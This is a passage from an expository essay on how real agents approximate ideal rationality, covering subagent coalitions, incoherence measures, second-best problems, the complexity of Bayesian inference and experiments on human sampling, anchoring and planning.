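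Lee and colleagues prove that averaging the members' distributions never benefits one member without harming another. This measure of welfare is higher for concentrated distributions, and an average is at least as spread out as the members' distributions typically are. Averaging is also equivalent to picking a member at random to be dictator, which is what Ngo's random ballot does until the voters strike deals. Multiplying the distributions can benefit every member, but only if there are at least three possible outcomes. With two, the product lies between the members' distributions, so at least one member's favourite outcome becomes less likely.

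Some sets of subagents are incompatible whatever their weights. When an agent gains by joining a coalition, its own subagents may lose. This complicates Ngo's hope for a "scale-free" theory, one that applies equally to parts of a mind, whole people and countries.

The theorems provide little evidence about whether real minds contain subagents. Lee and colleagues also prove that any distribution with no zero probabilities is a product of any number of different distributions, so finding such a decomposition is no evidence that the parts exist. Their model equates expecting an outcome with wanting it, but someone can expect rain without wanting it.

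### Hierarchical agency

A group can also change what its members want. Jan Kulveit, who leads the Alignment of Complex Systems research group, uses the term "hierarchical agency" for the theory that would cover this. In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, an interview by Daniel Filan, he gives the example of a cult whose members approve of what they do. Comparing utility functions shows no conflict, even though the cult has gained its power at its members' expense. In a well-functioning family, by contrast, belonging to the group makes members better able to get what they want.

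Existing theories cover parts of this. Social choice theory, the study of voting and other ways to combine preferences, describes how members influence a group, but the result is typically a decision or a contract, not another agent. Markets and traders influence each other, but Kulveit told Filan that prices allow only limited kinds of interaction, and that parts with less computing power may lose out altogether.

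In *Hierarchical Agency*, Kulveit asks for mathematics in which a group and its members are the same kind of object and each can have goals about the other, as when a company wants more loyal employees. He compares the study of such groups today to the study of conflict before game theory. He hopes this mathematics could even define what it means for a person to be kind to their own conflicting desires.

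No such formalism exists yet, but a comment on Kulveit's essay offers a toy model of when a group counts as one agent. In this model, a decision shows intent if it would be uniquely best for some beliefs and some utility function. Two players who each toss a coin pass this test individually, because tossing is best for someone who thinks the other player will anticipate any definite choice. The pair fails as a group because it has no opponent to outguess, and a lottery is then never uniquely best. Garrabrant's coalition, which strictly prefers a fair coin, would also fail for this reason. Whether a group is an agent therefore depends on which ideal we use to define agents.

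### Belief webs

In June 2026 Ngo proposed a looser structure, the belief web, in which each belief is consistent with its neighbours but not necessarily with all the others. Someone may believe that a shop opens every weekday, that today is a weekday and that the shop is shut today. Any two of these beliefs are compatible, so a mind that compares only two at a time can hold all three, but no probability distribution can assign a high probability to all three.

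Ngo treats actions as beliefs that come true because the agent holds them. On this view, an arm moves because the nervous system responds to the belief that it will. Goals are also beliefs, and Ngo illustrates this with a runner who has a 36% chance of winning a race after training and a 4% chance otherwise. If the runner's credence in training is 0.25, the credence in winning is

0.25 × 0.36 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.12.

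Active inference represents the goal by fixing the credence in winning at a higher number. If that number is 0.28, the credence in training must rise to 0.75 to restore consistency. But the runner should simply train, and the 0.75 results only from the arbitrary choice of 0.28. If the credence in winning were fixed at 0.5, no credence in training would restore consistency, and the runner would have to distort some other belief.

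In a belief web, a drive instead pulls the credence in winning upwards without fixing it. Evidence keeps the 36% and 4% nearly constant, but it doesn't constrain the credence in training, because any value is self-fulfilling. That credence can therefore rise almost to 1, which raises the credence in winning to about 0.36. A strong drive also causes some wishful thinking by raising the 36% slightly. Ngo suggests defining a fully rational agent as the limit in which drives become arbitrarily weak, and perhaps recovering a utility function from the agent's choices in that limit.

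There are no theorems about belief webs yet. Ngo does not know whether a web can reach its best equilibrium or would get stuck in a worse one, as when a runner never trains because they are sure they won't. It is also unclear what makes a belief true when its concepts are only more or less useful.

### The dispute with Wyeth

Cole Wyeth, who works on AIXI, disputed Ngo's claim that agents are coalitions. He argued that if every agent consists of subagents, the definition never reaches a bottom level. Ngo answered that it ends with very simple parts that we can describe as utility maximisers of narrow scope, such as one that tries to pick up a cup within the next second. Wyeth also pointed out that basic chess programs have no subagents. Neither does MC-AIXI, which has one model of the world and one reward signal. These examples show that an agent need not be a coalition, but they are weaker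 evidence about Ngo's main concern, agents that must invent new concepts.

Wyeth argues more broadly that subagents survive only if they help the whole predict the world and pursue its goals, and that evolution or training should turn the rest into mere components. The Portuguese man o' war is a colony of small organisms that specialise in floating, stinging, digesting or reproducing, but they work together so closely that people mistake it for a single jellyfish.

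Ngo replied that separate parts make an agent more robust. One part may devise a convoluted plan that a second part cannot fault in the plan's own terms, even though the second part has learned that such plans usually fail. If both parts had to use one set of concepts, the agent might lose that warning. The chess program Stockfish can do without rules of thumb because it calculates so far ahead, and Ngo expects coalitions to resemble AIXI only when agents can plan as well in the real world as Stockfish does in chess.

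Wyeth also considers coalitions unstable, because the subagents could pick a leader at random and then act as a group to maximise that leader's expected utility. Ngo answered that a random leader is far from the best available bargain. This is right if the subagents have a compromise worth 0.7 to each, since a random leader gives each only 0.5 on average. But if their only options are A and B, picking a random leader is the same as flipping the fair coin that geometric rationality recommends. Even the compromise does not require a coalition, because a single maximiser that added the two utilities would also choose it, since its total is 1.4 instead of 1. The case for keeping the subagents separate therefore depends on options they can't foresee and utilities they can't verify.

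Wyeth asked whether a coalition is just meant to behave approximately like an agent with one set of beliefs and goals. Ngo said no, because nobody knows what "approximately" means for an agent that is still learning the concepts its beliefs and goals depend on. Wyeth has since become less confident that Bayesian theory fully explains intelligence, partly because realizability may never hold for an embedded agent, but he still doubts that coalitions are the right alternative.

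## What it takes to approximate an ideal

Ngo's doubt about the word "approximately" applies to more than coalitions. Computer scientists write that a program approximates AIXI, psychologists that the brain approximates Bayes' rule, and philosophers that people ought to approximate coherence. These claims can mean at least four things:

- The agent's answers converge to the ideal's as it gets more time and memory.
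- Its answers are already close to the ideal's.
- It reaches its answers by steps that resemble the ideal's.
- It earns nearly as much as the ideal would.

### Four ways to bet on a tower

Suppose someone looks at a tower of bricks and must bet $1, at even odds, on whether it will fall. Given what they can see, the right credence that it will fall is 0.7. An ideal bettor bets that it will fall and wins 40 cents on average (0.7 × $1 − 0.3 × $1). Here are four other ways to bet.

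| Method | Converges with more computing? | Error in credence now | Steps like the ideal's? | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagine the tower once and trust the result | Yes, by imagining it more often | 0.3 or 0.7 | Partly | 16 cents |
| Assume that all tall towers fall | No | 0.3 | No | 40 cents |
| Remember that 65% of similar towers fell | No | 0.05 | No | 40 cents |
| Do the ideal calculation with one brick's weight wrong, and get 0.4 | No | 0.3 | Yes | −40 cents |

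A bettor who follows the rule about tall towers wins as much as the ideal bettor without calculating anything. The last bettor copies every step of the ideal calculation but loses as much as the ideal bettor wins.

A bettor's earnings also depend on which bets are offered. Suppose someone sells a ticket for 95 cents that pays $1 if the tower falls. The bettor who is certain that tall towers fall buys it and loses 25 cents on average. The bettor who remembers 65% turns it down, as the ideal bettor would.

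The limit-computable versions of AIXI converge, but no one can tell how close they are to their limit at any moment. *Thoughts on Logical Dutch Book Arguments* describes a similar gap in reasoning about mathematics. No computable set of credences can give every logical truth a 1 and every contradiction a 0, so a bookmaker who knew which credences were wrong could at any time exploit an agent who held them. If the credences converge to a coherent limit, each weakness eventually disappears, but others always remain. Low regret and bounded optimality, by contrast, concern how much an agent earns and imply nothing about how it reaches its decisions.

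### Measuring incoherence

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a common view that a reflective adult who checks many beliefs for consistency is more rational than a child who checks few, although neither can check them all. Making such comparisons precise requires a measure of how far someone is from coherence. The philosopher Julia Staffel has developed such measures, partly with Glauber De Bona. According to *Settling the Unsettled*, Staffel's book *Unsettled Thoughts* argues that rationality comes in degrees and that thinkers who can't be ideally rational should try to approximate the ideal.

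De Bona and Staffel measure the incoherence of a set of credences c by its distance from the nearest coherent set:

I(c) = min over coherent y of d(c, y).

One choice for d is the squared distance, which adds up the squared differences between the credences in c and those in y. Another measure of incoherence is the largest loss a bookmaker can guarantee the agent, divided by the total stakes.

Suppose someone has equal credences that a coin will land heads and that it will land tails. The nearest coherent credences are 0.5 and 0.5. The table also gives the Brier score, which measures inaccuracy by adding up the squared differences between each credence and the truth, counted as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Here, the score is the same whichever way the coin lands.

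| Credence in each of heads and tails | Squared distance from coherence | Certain loss per $1 staked | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.18 | 30 cents | 0.68 |
| 0.3 | 0.08 | 20 cents | 0.58 |
| 0.4 | 0.02 | 10 cents | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 cents | 0.50 |

All three measures fall together. De Bona and Staffel proved a general version of this result. With suitable measures, there is always a way to reduce incoherence that is certain to improve accuracy and also makes the agent less vulnerable to Dutch books. The squared distance equals the largest improvement in the Brier score that the agent could guarantee by changing its credences, which is 0.18 for an agent with credences of 0.2 and 0.2.

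The guarantee covers moves straight towards the nearest coherent credences, and other moves can make credences less accurate. If the same person switched to 0.9 for heads and 0.1 for tails, their credences would be coherent, but if the coin landed tails, their Brier score would rise from 0.68 to 1.62.

Konek's *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value* shows that even the straight move can be a mistake. Suppose the person with credences of 0.2 in heads and 0.2 in tails knows that the coin lands heads 20% of the time. They can take a safe bet, which pays 3 on heads and 4 on tails, or a risky one, which loses 1 on heads and pays 6 on tails. Using their credence in heads, they value the safe bet at 3.8 and the risky one at 4.6, and correctly take the risky one. If they move to 0.5 and 0.5, they value the safe bet at 3.5 and the risky one at 2.5. They then take the safe bet,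 which lowers their true expected payoff by 0.8, although no bookmaker can now exploit them.

Their original credences were not good either. If they had used their credence of 0.2 in tails, they would have chosen the safe bet from the start. The right correction was to keep 0.2 for heads and raise tails to 0.8. Staffel advised moving towards the nearest coherent credences only for people with no evidence that favours another direction, so this example shows a limit of the advice but doesn't refute it. Konek objects to treating immunity from Dutch books as the measure of practical value, since a conspiracy theorist can be as coherent as an expert forecaster. Konek instead measures how well credences guide choices across many possible decisions. If that measure is similar enough to the measure of accuracy, some path towards coherence is still certain to improve both accuracy and practical value.

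A further difficulty is that new evidence can change which of two people is closer to coherence. In *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, Babic describes two people with incoherent credences about a coin's bias, the first closer to coherence than the second. Both toss the coin once and update by a version of Bayes' rule. The first is still closer to coherence if it lands heads, but the second is closer if it lands tails. Neither has reasoned any worse than before, so Babic objects that who counts as more rational depends on luck.

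The objection assumes a particular way of updating. Babic doesn't rescale the new credences to add up to 1, because that would erase the incoherence under study. De Bona and Staffel (2021), in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, point out that the standard rule isn't defined for people who start out incoherent, and they extend one of the main arguments for it to cover such people. Until there is agreement on how an incoherent person should update, Babic's example counts against combining this measure with this rule, and it is unclear which of the two is wrong.

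### The problem of the second best

In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that if a system can't meet one of the conditions for an optimum, meeting as many of the others as possible may make things worse. This can also happen within a single agent.

Suppose a project has a 0.3 chance of success, pays 10 if it succeeds and costs 2. Its expected value is 3 − 2 = 1, so the ideal agent accepts it. Another agent believes that both the chance and the cost are twice their true values. It calculates 6 − 4 = 2 and also accepts. If an adviser then corrects the agent's estimate of the chance but not of the cost, the agent calculates 3 − 4 = −1 and rejects the project.

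The adviser has removed one of two errors and made the agent's decisions worse. Before the correction, the agent would have judged every such project correctly as long as no true chance of success was above 0.5, because doubling both the chance and the cost doubles the expected value without changing its sign. Now it doubles only the cost, so it refuses any project whose expected payoff is more than the cost but less than twice the cost.

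Philosophers disagree about how often this happens to beliefs. Daoust (2024), in *What Second-Best Epistemology Could Be*, finds that second-best problems arise for Bayesian reasoners in some circumstances, and also when people divide up the work of inquiry. *The Epistemology of Second Best*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, warns that a partial move towards an ideal may be better or worse even by the ideal's own standards.

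The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz partly defends approximation. If we describe each state of affairs by the features that are valuable in themselves, and more of each feature is always better, then the best achievable state is plausibly also the closest to the ideal. In the project example, an accurate estimate is valuable only because it leads to good decisions. Measured by earnings, the agent with two errors matches the ideal and the corrected agent does not, so there is no paradox. This defence is sound, but it gives little practical guidance, because an agent usually wants to reduce its errors when it can't tell directly which choices will pay best.

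Correcting one error is safe when the agent's other errors don't compensate for it. If the agent had known the true cost, correcting its estimate of the chance could only have improved its decisions. An adviser therefore has to know how an agent's errors interact before recommending that it move closer to the ideal.

### Hard problems that stay hard

Many psychologists accept that exact Bayesian reasoning takes too much computation for a brain, and propose that the brain approximates it. This assumes that approximation is easier, and computer scientists have studied whether it is using Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects, plus a table for each variable that gives its probabilities for every combination of values of its direct causes. Inference means calculating the probabilities of some variables given the observed values of others.

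In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference is NP-hard. A method that was fast for every network could also be used to solve a huge family of puzzles quickly, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. Suppose a logic puzzle has 100 yes-or-no unknowns. We can build a network in which a fair coin toss sets each unknown and a lamp lights up exactly when the settings solve the puzzle. The chance that the lamp is on is the number of solutions divided by 2¹⁰⁰, so anyone who can compute it knows whether the puzzle has a solution.

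Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximate inference is also NP-hard in general. Huggins (2013), in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, explains that this covers two kinds of approximation. A relative approximation V of a probability p must be within a factor of 1 + ε:

p/(1 + ε) ≤ V ≤ p(1 + ε).

V is 0 exactly when p is 0, so any relative approximation of the lamp's chance shows whether the puzzle has a solution.

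An absolute approximation only has to be within ε of p, but even with an allowed error of 0.4, a fast method would also give us a fast way to solve the puzzle. Suppose the method could always estimate, to within 0.4, the chance that the first coin shows "yes" given that the lamp is on. We could then set the first unknown to "yes" if the estimate is above 0.5 and to "no" otherwise. If every solution has "yes" there, the true chance is 1 and the estimate is at least 0.6, so this rule can't eliminate the last solution. We could set the other unknowns the same way, adding each setting to the observations before making the next estimate. After 100 estimates, the settings solve the puzzle if it has a solution. Fast randomised methods can't guarantee this accuracy either, unless another widely held belief about computation is false.

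*Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, by Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij, brought such results to psychologists' attention. Their example is the search for the most probable explanation of some observations. It is NP-hard to find an explanation nearly as probable as the best one, or even one whose probability exceeds a fixed threshold, however low.

Modellers may find this surprising, because their approximate algorithms often run fast and give good answers. Kwisthout and colleagues reply that the algorithms do so only on some networks, and that restricting the problem to those networks makes it manageable. For example, a network may have low tree width, which means roughly that its connections form a tree or nearly do. In a chain of 100 yes-or-no variables, where each depends only on the one before, a computer can find the exact best explanation in a few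 hundred small steps instead of comparing 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, so the speed comes from the network's structure and not from approximation.

An explanation can also be approximate in different ways. Kwisthout (2015), in *Tree-Width and the Computational Complexity of MAP Approximations in Bayesian Networks*, distinguishes approximation by value, structure, rank and expectation, and argues that all four are intractable in general. Suppose a car won't start. The most probable explanation, at 40%, is a dead battery with a full tank and a working starter motor. The next, at 39%, is a good battery with an empty tank and a broken starter motor. This second explanation is a good approximation by value, because its probability is close to the highest, and by rank, because it comes second, but it gets every part of the structure wrong. A dead battery with an empty tank and a working starter motor is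 closer in structure, with two parts out of three right, but might have a probability of only 1%. Approximation by expectation allows the algorithm to be random, as long as it usually finds the best explanation.

Defenders of approximation can partly reply that approximate methods may need milder restrictions than exact ones. Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, trace the hardness to extreme probabilities. Their randomised method is fast if changing a variable's causes never multiplies the probability of any of its values by too much. If rain raises the chance of wet grass from 0.3 to 0.9, that probability triples, and the probability of dry grass falls from 0.7 to 0.1, a factor of seven. The chance of the puzzle's lamp being on goes from 0 to 1, and no finite factor can produce that change. The condition helps most when there are few observations,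 because many weak clues can together be as decisive as a single certain clue. Kwisthout found that a randomised algorithm can sometimes find the best explanation even in a network with high tree width, if that explanation is probable enough.

These results show that approximation can extend the range of problems a brain could handle, but only if the problems are also restricted in some way. Someone who claims that the brain approximates Bayesian inference therefore needs to specify for which problems. They could reply that brains face only the problems that occur in nature, but they would also need some reason to think that those problems have the required structure.

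### From the algorithm to the mind

In *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are (Epistemically) Rational?*, Levy (2023) argues that even if psychologists found an approximate Bayesian algorithm that predicts people's judgements well, this would not show that people are approximately rational.

Levy's main example is a model of how people judge whether a tower of bricks will fall. In the model, people mentally simulate the tower only a few times, using roughly Newtonian physics and allowing for some uncertainty about where the bricks are. Physicists use the same method, Monte Carlo simulation, with far more repetitions. For a tower with a 70% chance of falling, an estimate from 10,000 simulations is typically off by about half a percentage point, and one from five simulations by about 20 points.

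Levy thinks people usually call a method an approximation because someone is using it to get a good enough answer with little effort, because it comes very close to the correct answer under known conditions, or for both reasons. Both apply to the physicist's simulation, but usually neither applies to the psychologist's model, which includes no assumption that people are trying to save effort and uses far too few repetitions to come close. Levy suspects that modellers took the word "approximation" from physics and statistics, where it was accurate, and applied it to the mind, where it may not be.

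The errors can be serious. In one experiment, people judged it more likely that a tower would fall with certain bricks landing in front of others than that it would fall at all. This violates the rules of probability, since the tower has to fall in both cases. Defenders of the model suggested that people make this mistake because they imagine only part of the scene. Levy points out that this may explain the judgement well without making it rational.

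Advocates of resource rationality would answer that a few simulations may be the best use of a limited brain. Levy replies that this changes the question from whether someone's credences fit the evidence to whether they used their effort wisely. Both sides can be right, because Lieder and Griffiths make a claim about earnings and Levy makes one about closeness to the correct credences. Levy also accepts that a more forgiving standard may suit everyday life, but wants to keep the stricter one for science.

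Levy argues convincingly that a model's name is no basis for judging how rational people are. But this argument does not show that people's answers are far from the Bayesian ones. To find out whether they are, psychologists have to compare people's answers with the correct ones, problem by problem.

### Which part is the preference?

It is also hard to say whether an agent's steps resemble the ideal's. In *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent*, Aronowitz imagines a diner who slightly prefers eggplant to Xi'an noodles. The diner then notices Lanzhou noodles on the menu, which they like less than the Xi'an noodles, and is now drawn to the Xi'an noodles. People often switch like this when a similar but worse option appears. This seems irrational, because an option they won't choose shouldn't reverse their ranking of the other two.

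In 2016 Andrew Howes and colleagues explained such switches by assuming that people have stable utilities but can observe them only through noisy samples. People can then learn more about a dish's value by comparing it with another dish. Suppose the values of dishes are spread evenly between 0 and 100. A dish the diner knows nothing about is worth 50 on average, but a dish that is better than a randomly chosen one is worth about 67. If the diner values the eggplant at 55, they should switch to the Xi'an noodles once they notice that they like them more than the Lanzhou noodles.

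Aronowitz compares this with a second model, adapted from an earlier proposal by Icard. It has the same samples and equations and predicts the same choices, but it has no hidden utilities. The diner's preferences are their disposition to produce such samples. Similarly, a Galton box is a board of pegs that scatters falling balls into a bell-shaped pile, so each ball is a sample from a bell curve, although the curve isn't stored anywhere in the box.

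The diner is rational in a different way in each model. In Howes and colleagues' model, the diner has consistent preferences and does as well as possible with limited access to them, but sometimes chooses against them. In the model based on Icard's proposal, the diner's choices always express their preferences, but the preferences don't form a consistent ranking.

Aronowitz doubts that any of the usual kinds of evidence can settle this:

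- The theory of ideal agents doesn't mention inner parts. A Dutch book argument, for example, depends only on which bets an agent accepts.
- Brain scans can't settle it by themselves, because no one has specified what would count as finding a utility in the brain.
- Simplicity helps only in extreme cases. If people were almost perfectly consistent, the sampling would be a needless complication, and if they were almost random, hidden utilities would explain very little. People seem to be somewhere in between.

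Aronowitz thinks the answer will have to come from new norms for imperfect agents, such as norms of efficiency and partial coherence. Experiments can still settle a lot, including whether people sample at all. But if Aronowitz is right that the ideal has no inner parts, an agent's steps can't resemble the ideal's until someone chooses a procedure to represent it. The steps in the tower example came from one way of calculating a credence, and other methods could have reached the same 0.7.

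### Near-perfect or near-random

Comparing earnings avoids this problem, but it requires choosing a zero point. The bettor who imagines the tower once wins 16 cents on average, and the ideal bettor wins 40. The first bettor gets 40% of the way to the ideal if zero is what a bettor who tosses a coin earns, and 70% of the way if zero is what a bettor who always picks the wrong side earns.

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, illustrates how extreme this effect can be. On his scale, an agent that acts at random scores 0, and one with unlimited intelligence that pursues everything people want, such as health, friendship and security, scores 1. The second agent could work out cures for many diseases from a few research articles, or build a superintelligence to do the rest. Armstrong guesses that a person would score perhaps 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, which is almost indistinguishable from random.

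Random movements would rarely achieve what people do every day. Walking to a door takes at least twenty actions. If each action has at least one alternative that would spoil the walk, a random agent succeeds at most once in 2²⁰ attempts, or about a million. Its chance of completing seventeen such walks in a row is at most about 1 in 10¹⁰². By this measure, people look almost perfect, because they routinely steer the world into a minute fraction of the possible outcomes.

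Armstrong's figure for the human score is only a guess, but his conclusion doesn't depend on it. Nobody can say how rational people are without specifying what to compare them with and how to measure the difference. One reader objected to comparing people with an unlimited intelligence, arguing that nobody is irrational for failing to fly away from a lion. Bounded optimality addresses this objection by setting the top of the scale at the best program for the agent's own machine. Nobody knows what that program is for a human brain or how much it would achieve.

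## What experiments on human judgement and planning show

Nobody can identify the best program for a human brain, but psychologists can often calculate the best way to do a small task and compare people's performance with it. Chater (2025), in *Foundations of Rationality*, notes that rational models succeed mostly in areas such as vision and the control of movement, while people tested directly on logic, probability and choice keep breaking the rules. He is dissatisfied with the popular explanation that the mind has a fast, error-prone system and a slow, rational one, because seeing and moving are fast and need no deliberation. Another explanation is that the mind replaces exact calculation with a few samples, which is good enough for some purposes but not for others.

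### Deciding from a few samples

According to the sampling hypothesis, a person choosing between two possible answers to a question imagines one way things might be and notes which answer would then be right. The more probable a case is, the more likely they are to imagine it. They may repeat this a few times, then give the most frequent answer. Vul, Goodman and colleagues worked out how many cases, or samples, such a person should imagine in *One and Done?* (2014).

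If the better answer is right with probability p, and the person chooses it with probability q, they are right with probability

qp + (1 − q)(1 − p).

Suppose p is 0.7, as with the tower of bricks. With one sample, q is also 0.7, and the person is right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. With three samples, the majority favours the better answer with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784, so the person is right 61% of the time. An ideal reasoner always gives the better answer and is right 70% of the time.

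Extra samples also take time. Suppose the person faces such questions all day and earns $1 for each right answer and nothing for a wrong one. Each sample takes one second, and acting on each decision takes 10 seconds.

| Samples per decision | Right answers | Decisions per hour | Earnings per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a coin toss) | 50% | 360 | $180 |
| 1 | 58% | 327 | $190 |
| 3 | 61% | 277 | $170 |
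| 5 | 63% | 240 | $152 |

Taking one sample is the best choice here. Working out the exact probability would be better only if it took less than about 3.3 seconds. The best number of samples depends on the stakes, however. If every wrong answer lost $1, five samples would earn about $65 an hour and one sample only $52. Vul and colleagues averaged over questions of every difficulty and found that, even with this penalty, one sample is best when acting takes less than ten times as long as drawing a sample.

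The main evidence for sampling is how people's answers vary. In 2006 Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum asked people to predict everyday quantities, such as the total baking time of a cake that has been in the oven for 45 minutes. The median answers closely matched those of a Bayesian who knew the real distribution of baking times. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei objected that such figures are averages over many people. They could reproduce the results by assuming that each person remembered only two cases, and they considered this a different theory from the Bayesian one. Vul and colleagues accept that people use only a few samples, but reply that a few are nearly as good as many for making decisions. As in Levy's dispute with resource rationality, one side is judging how accurate people's beliefs are and the other how well decisions based on those beliefs turn out.

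A study of how people learn categories gives stronger evidence, because it examined individuals. Noah Goodman and colleagues reanalysed the answers of more than 100 people who had learned to sort objects into two groups and then classified seven test objects. For each object, the share of people who chose the first group almost exactly matched the probability that a Bayesian model gave it. But the model predicted individuals' patterns of answers poorly, even with some random error added. Suppose two rules are equally probable and disagree about every object. Someone who weighs both rules has no reason to favour either group for any object, so their answers should follow neither rule consistently. People's actual answers were closer to what we would expect if each person had sampled one rule and applied it to all seven objects.

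If people sample because thinking takes effort, they should take more samples when more is at stake. Vul and colleagues tested this prediction using 25 earlier studies of probability matching. When a light flashes on the left 70% of the time, many people predict "left" on about 70% of trials. They are right 58% of the time, but would be right 70% of the time if they always predicted "left". A person who took one sample per decision would match in this way. Across the studies, the estimated number of samples people used correlated at 0.61 with the money they could gain by not matching (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.81).

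This shows that people choose better when it pays more, but it is weaker evidence that they take more samples. Vul and colleagues inferred the number of samples from the choices, and higher stakes might have made people pay more attention to the lights. The calculations of the stakes and the number of samples also both use the probability of the more likely outcome, which could by itself produce some correlation between them.

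### Anchoring as stopping early

In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune, asked people whether African countries' share of United Nations membership was above or below the number it landed on, and then asked them to estimate the share. People gave higher estimates after the wheel landed on a high number. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the number, or anchor, and adjust away from it too little.

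On the resource-rational account, people adjust from an anchor in small steps and stop when the next step would improve the estimate too little to justify the time. Suppose someone's anchor is 10 minutes from the truth, each step closes a fifth of the remaining distance, and each minute of error loses 10 points. The first step saves 20 points, the next 16, and so on. If each step takes time worth 10 points, the person should stop after four steps, still 4.1 minutes off. If each step takes time worth 5 points, they should stop after seven, 2.1 minutes off. The bias toward the anchor should therefore shrink when errors lose more points and grow when time is worth more.

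In *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, Lieder, Griffiths and Huys (2018) tested this by asking people to predict when a commuter would leave a bus stop. Participants saw the timetable, ten past departure times and the time the commuter had reached the stop. Each prediction could earn up to 100 points. Everyone did four versions of the task, in which they lost 30 points for every second they took, 10 points for each unit of error, both, or neither. The first experiment supplied no anchor, and the analysis covered 24 people. In the second, 43 people had to say whether the commuter would leave before or after a given time, and then make each prediction.

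The table gives the average adjustment, as a percentage of the distance from the estimated anchor to the actual departure time.

| What participants lost points for | No anchor supplied | Anchor supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.6% | 30.0% |
| Errors only | 57.8% | 44.4% |
| Time only | 19.6% | 24.5% |
| Errors and time | 42.5% | 32.0% |

In both experiments, people adjusted most when they lost points only for errors, and least when they lost points only for time. They did so even though the stakes were tiny; in the first experiment, a second was worth three-tenths of a cent. Predictions also depended on the supplied anchor, averaging 12.1 minutes after a late anchor and 10.0 after an early one.

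The percentages themselves are harder to interpret, because the actual departure times were partly random. Even a perfect forecaster would have predicted too late a time when the bus was prompt and too early a time when it was very late, so an adjustment below 100% doesn't prove a bias. The comparison between conditions avoids this problem, because the buses' delays did not depend on the incentives. Lieder and colleagues also point out that with only two levels of each penalty, they can't tell whether people fine-tune the number of steps or merely switch between a quick method and a careful one.

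People remember extreme events unusually well and overestimate how often they happen. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* proposes that this bias, too, could be a rational use of limited time. Suppose a gamble wins $1 with a probability of 99% and loses $1,000 otherwise, so that it loses about $9 on average. Someone who imagines three outcomes in proportion to their probability will overlook the loss 97% of the time and accept the gamble. If each outcome they imagine has a 50% chance of being the loss, they will overlook it only 12.5% of the time. They will then usually make the better choice and decline, although they will also overestimate how common such losses are.

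### Planning with hidden rewards

Psychologists can't watch someone think several steps ahead, and many different trains of thought lead to the same choice. In 2022 a group of them addressed this with a game in which people had to click to see what lay ahead. Players moved a cartoon spider three steps through a web, where each circle hid a value of −10, −5, +5 or +10 points, all equally likely. Before moving, they could reveal circles one at a time, but each click brought a three-second wait. The game is small enough for a computer to find the best policy for clicking. If each click is treated as a computation, this is the ideal metareasoner's policy.

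In the first experiment, 95 people earned on average 4.9 points more per round than random clicking would have, and 0.9 points less than the best possible score for their number of clicks. About 82% of their clicks continued a path that looked at least as good as any other, compared with 52% for random clicking. Like the ideal, they tended to stop when one path was well ahead of the next best, but they were less sensitive to the size of the lead than they should have been.

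The second experiment is the most informative because the best policy differed between groups. Its 298 participants chose among four paths of five circles each.

- One group found large values only in the first circle of each path. The best policy was to check the start of every path, and people tended to do that.
- A second group found large values only in the last circle, which was worth 20 points with a probability of two-thirds and −40 otherwise. The best policy was to follow one path to its end, because a player who finds the 20 has little to gain by looking further. People in this group mostly did so, ignoring small losses on the way.
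- The last group could find large values anywhere, and mostly followed whichever path looked best so far.

No single rule of thumb predicts all three patterns. A third experiment, with 291 people, allowed clicks in any order. When the values grew along the path, most people looked at the end first and worked backwards. When the values were equally large everywhere, people looked ahead in order more often than they needed to. In that case, 92% of their clicks followed on from a circle they had already revealed, compared with 76% for the ideal. The habit did little harm in the game, and it may suit ordinary life, where people often can't see which situations are possible later until they have thought through the earlier ones.

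In the last experiment, 93 people planned road trips and typed in town names to find out hotel prices. They rarely looked up a town out of order, but did so more often when it was more useful. In seven of the eight environments across the four experiments, the optimal model predicted people's searches better than any combination of familiar heuristics. The usual shortcut in metareasoning, which values each computation as if it were the last, generally predicted searches poorly.

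This is good evidence that people adapt how they search to the task. It is weaker evidence of how they choose how much to think, since the researchers estimated how reluctant each person was to click from that person's own behaviour. The game also lacked several difficulties of real planning. Revealed values stayed on the screen, so players didn't have to remember them. The spider always went where they sent it, and they had many rounds of practice with immediate feedback.

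### Simplifying the problem first

People can also save effort before they start to plan, by leaving things out of their picture of the task. *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (2021) calls this value-guided construal. A construal is the set of details the planner takes into account, and the best one gives the highest value of

(utility of the resulting plan) − (cost of keeping those details in mind).

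Suppose someone wants to cross a yard. The direct route takes 10 steps, but a wall blocks it. A walker who plans around the wall needs 11 steps, while one who forgets it walks into it and needs 14. A van is parked close to the route but not in the way. If keeping each object in mind takes as much effort as walking one step, the four possible construals compare as follows.

| Objects in mind | Steps walked | Effort of remembering | Total |
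|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| The wall | 11 | 1 | 12 |
| The van | 14 | 1 | 15 |
| Both | 11 | 2 | 13 |

The best planner therefore thinks about the wall and ignores the van, however near it is. In experiments using mazes with several obstacles, the model's preregistered predictions explained which obstacles people reported being aware of and which they could recall afterwards. These results count against the idea that people plan with a complete map and merely search it badly.

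Mazes make it easy to control what people see, but they are very different from everyday tasks. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) applies the same theory to driving and uses it to infer from behaviour what someone was attending to. For example, a driver who overtakes while thinking only about the car in front may plan a manoeuvre that hits a car in the next lane. An observer who assumed the driver had noticed everything might wrongly conclude that the driver didn't mind the risk.

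### Evidence of suboptimal decisions

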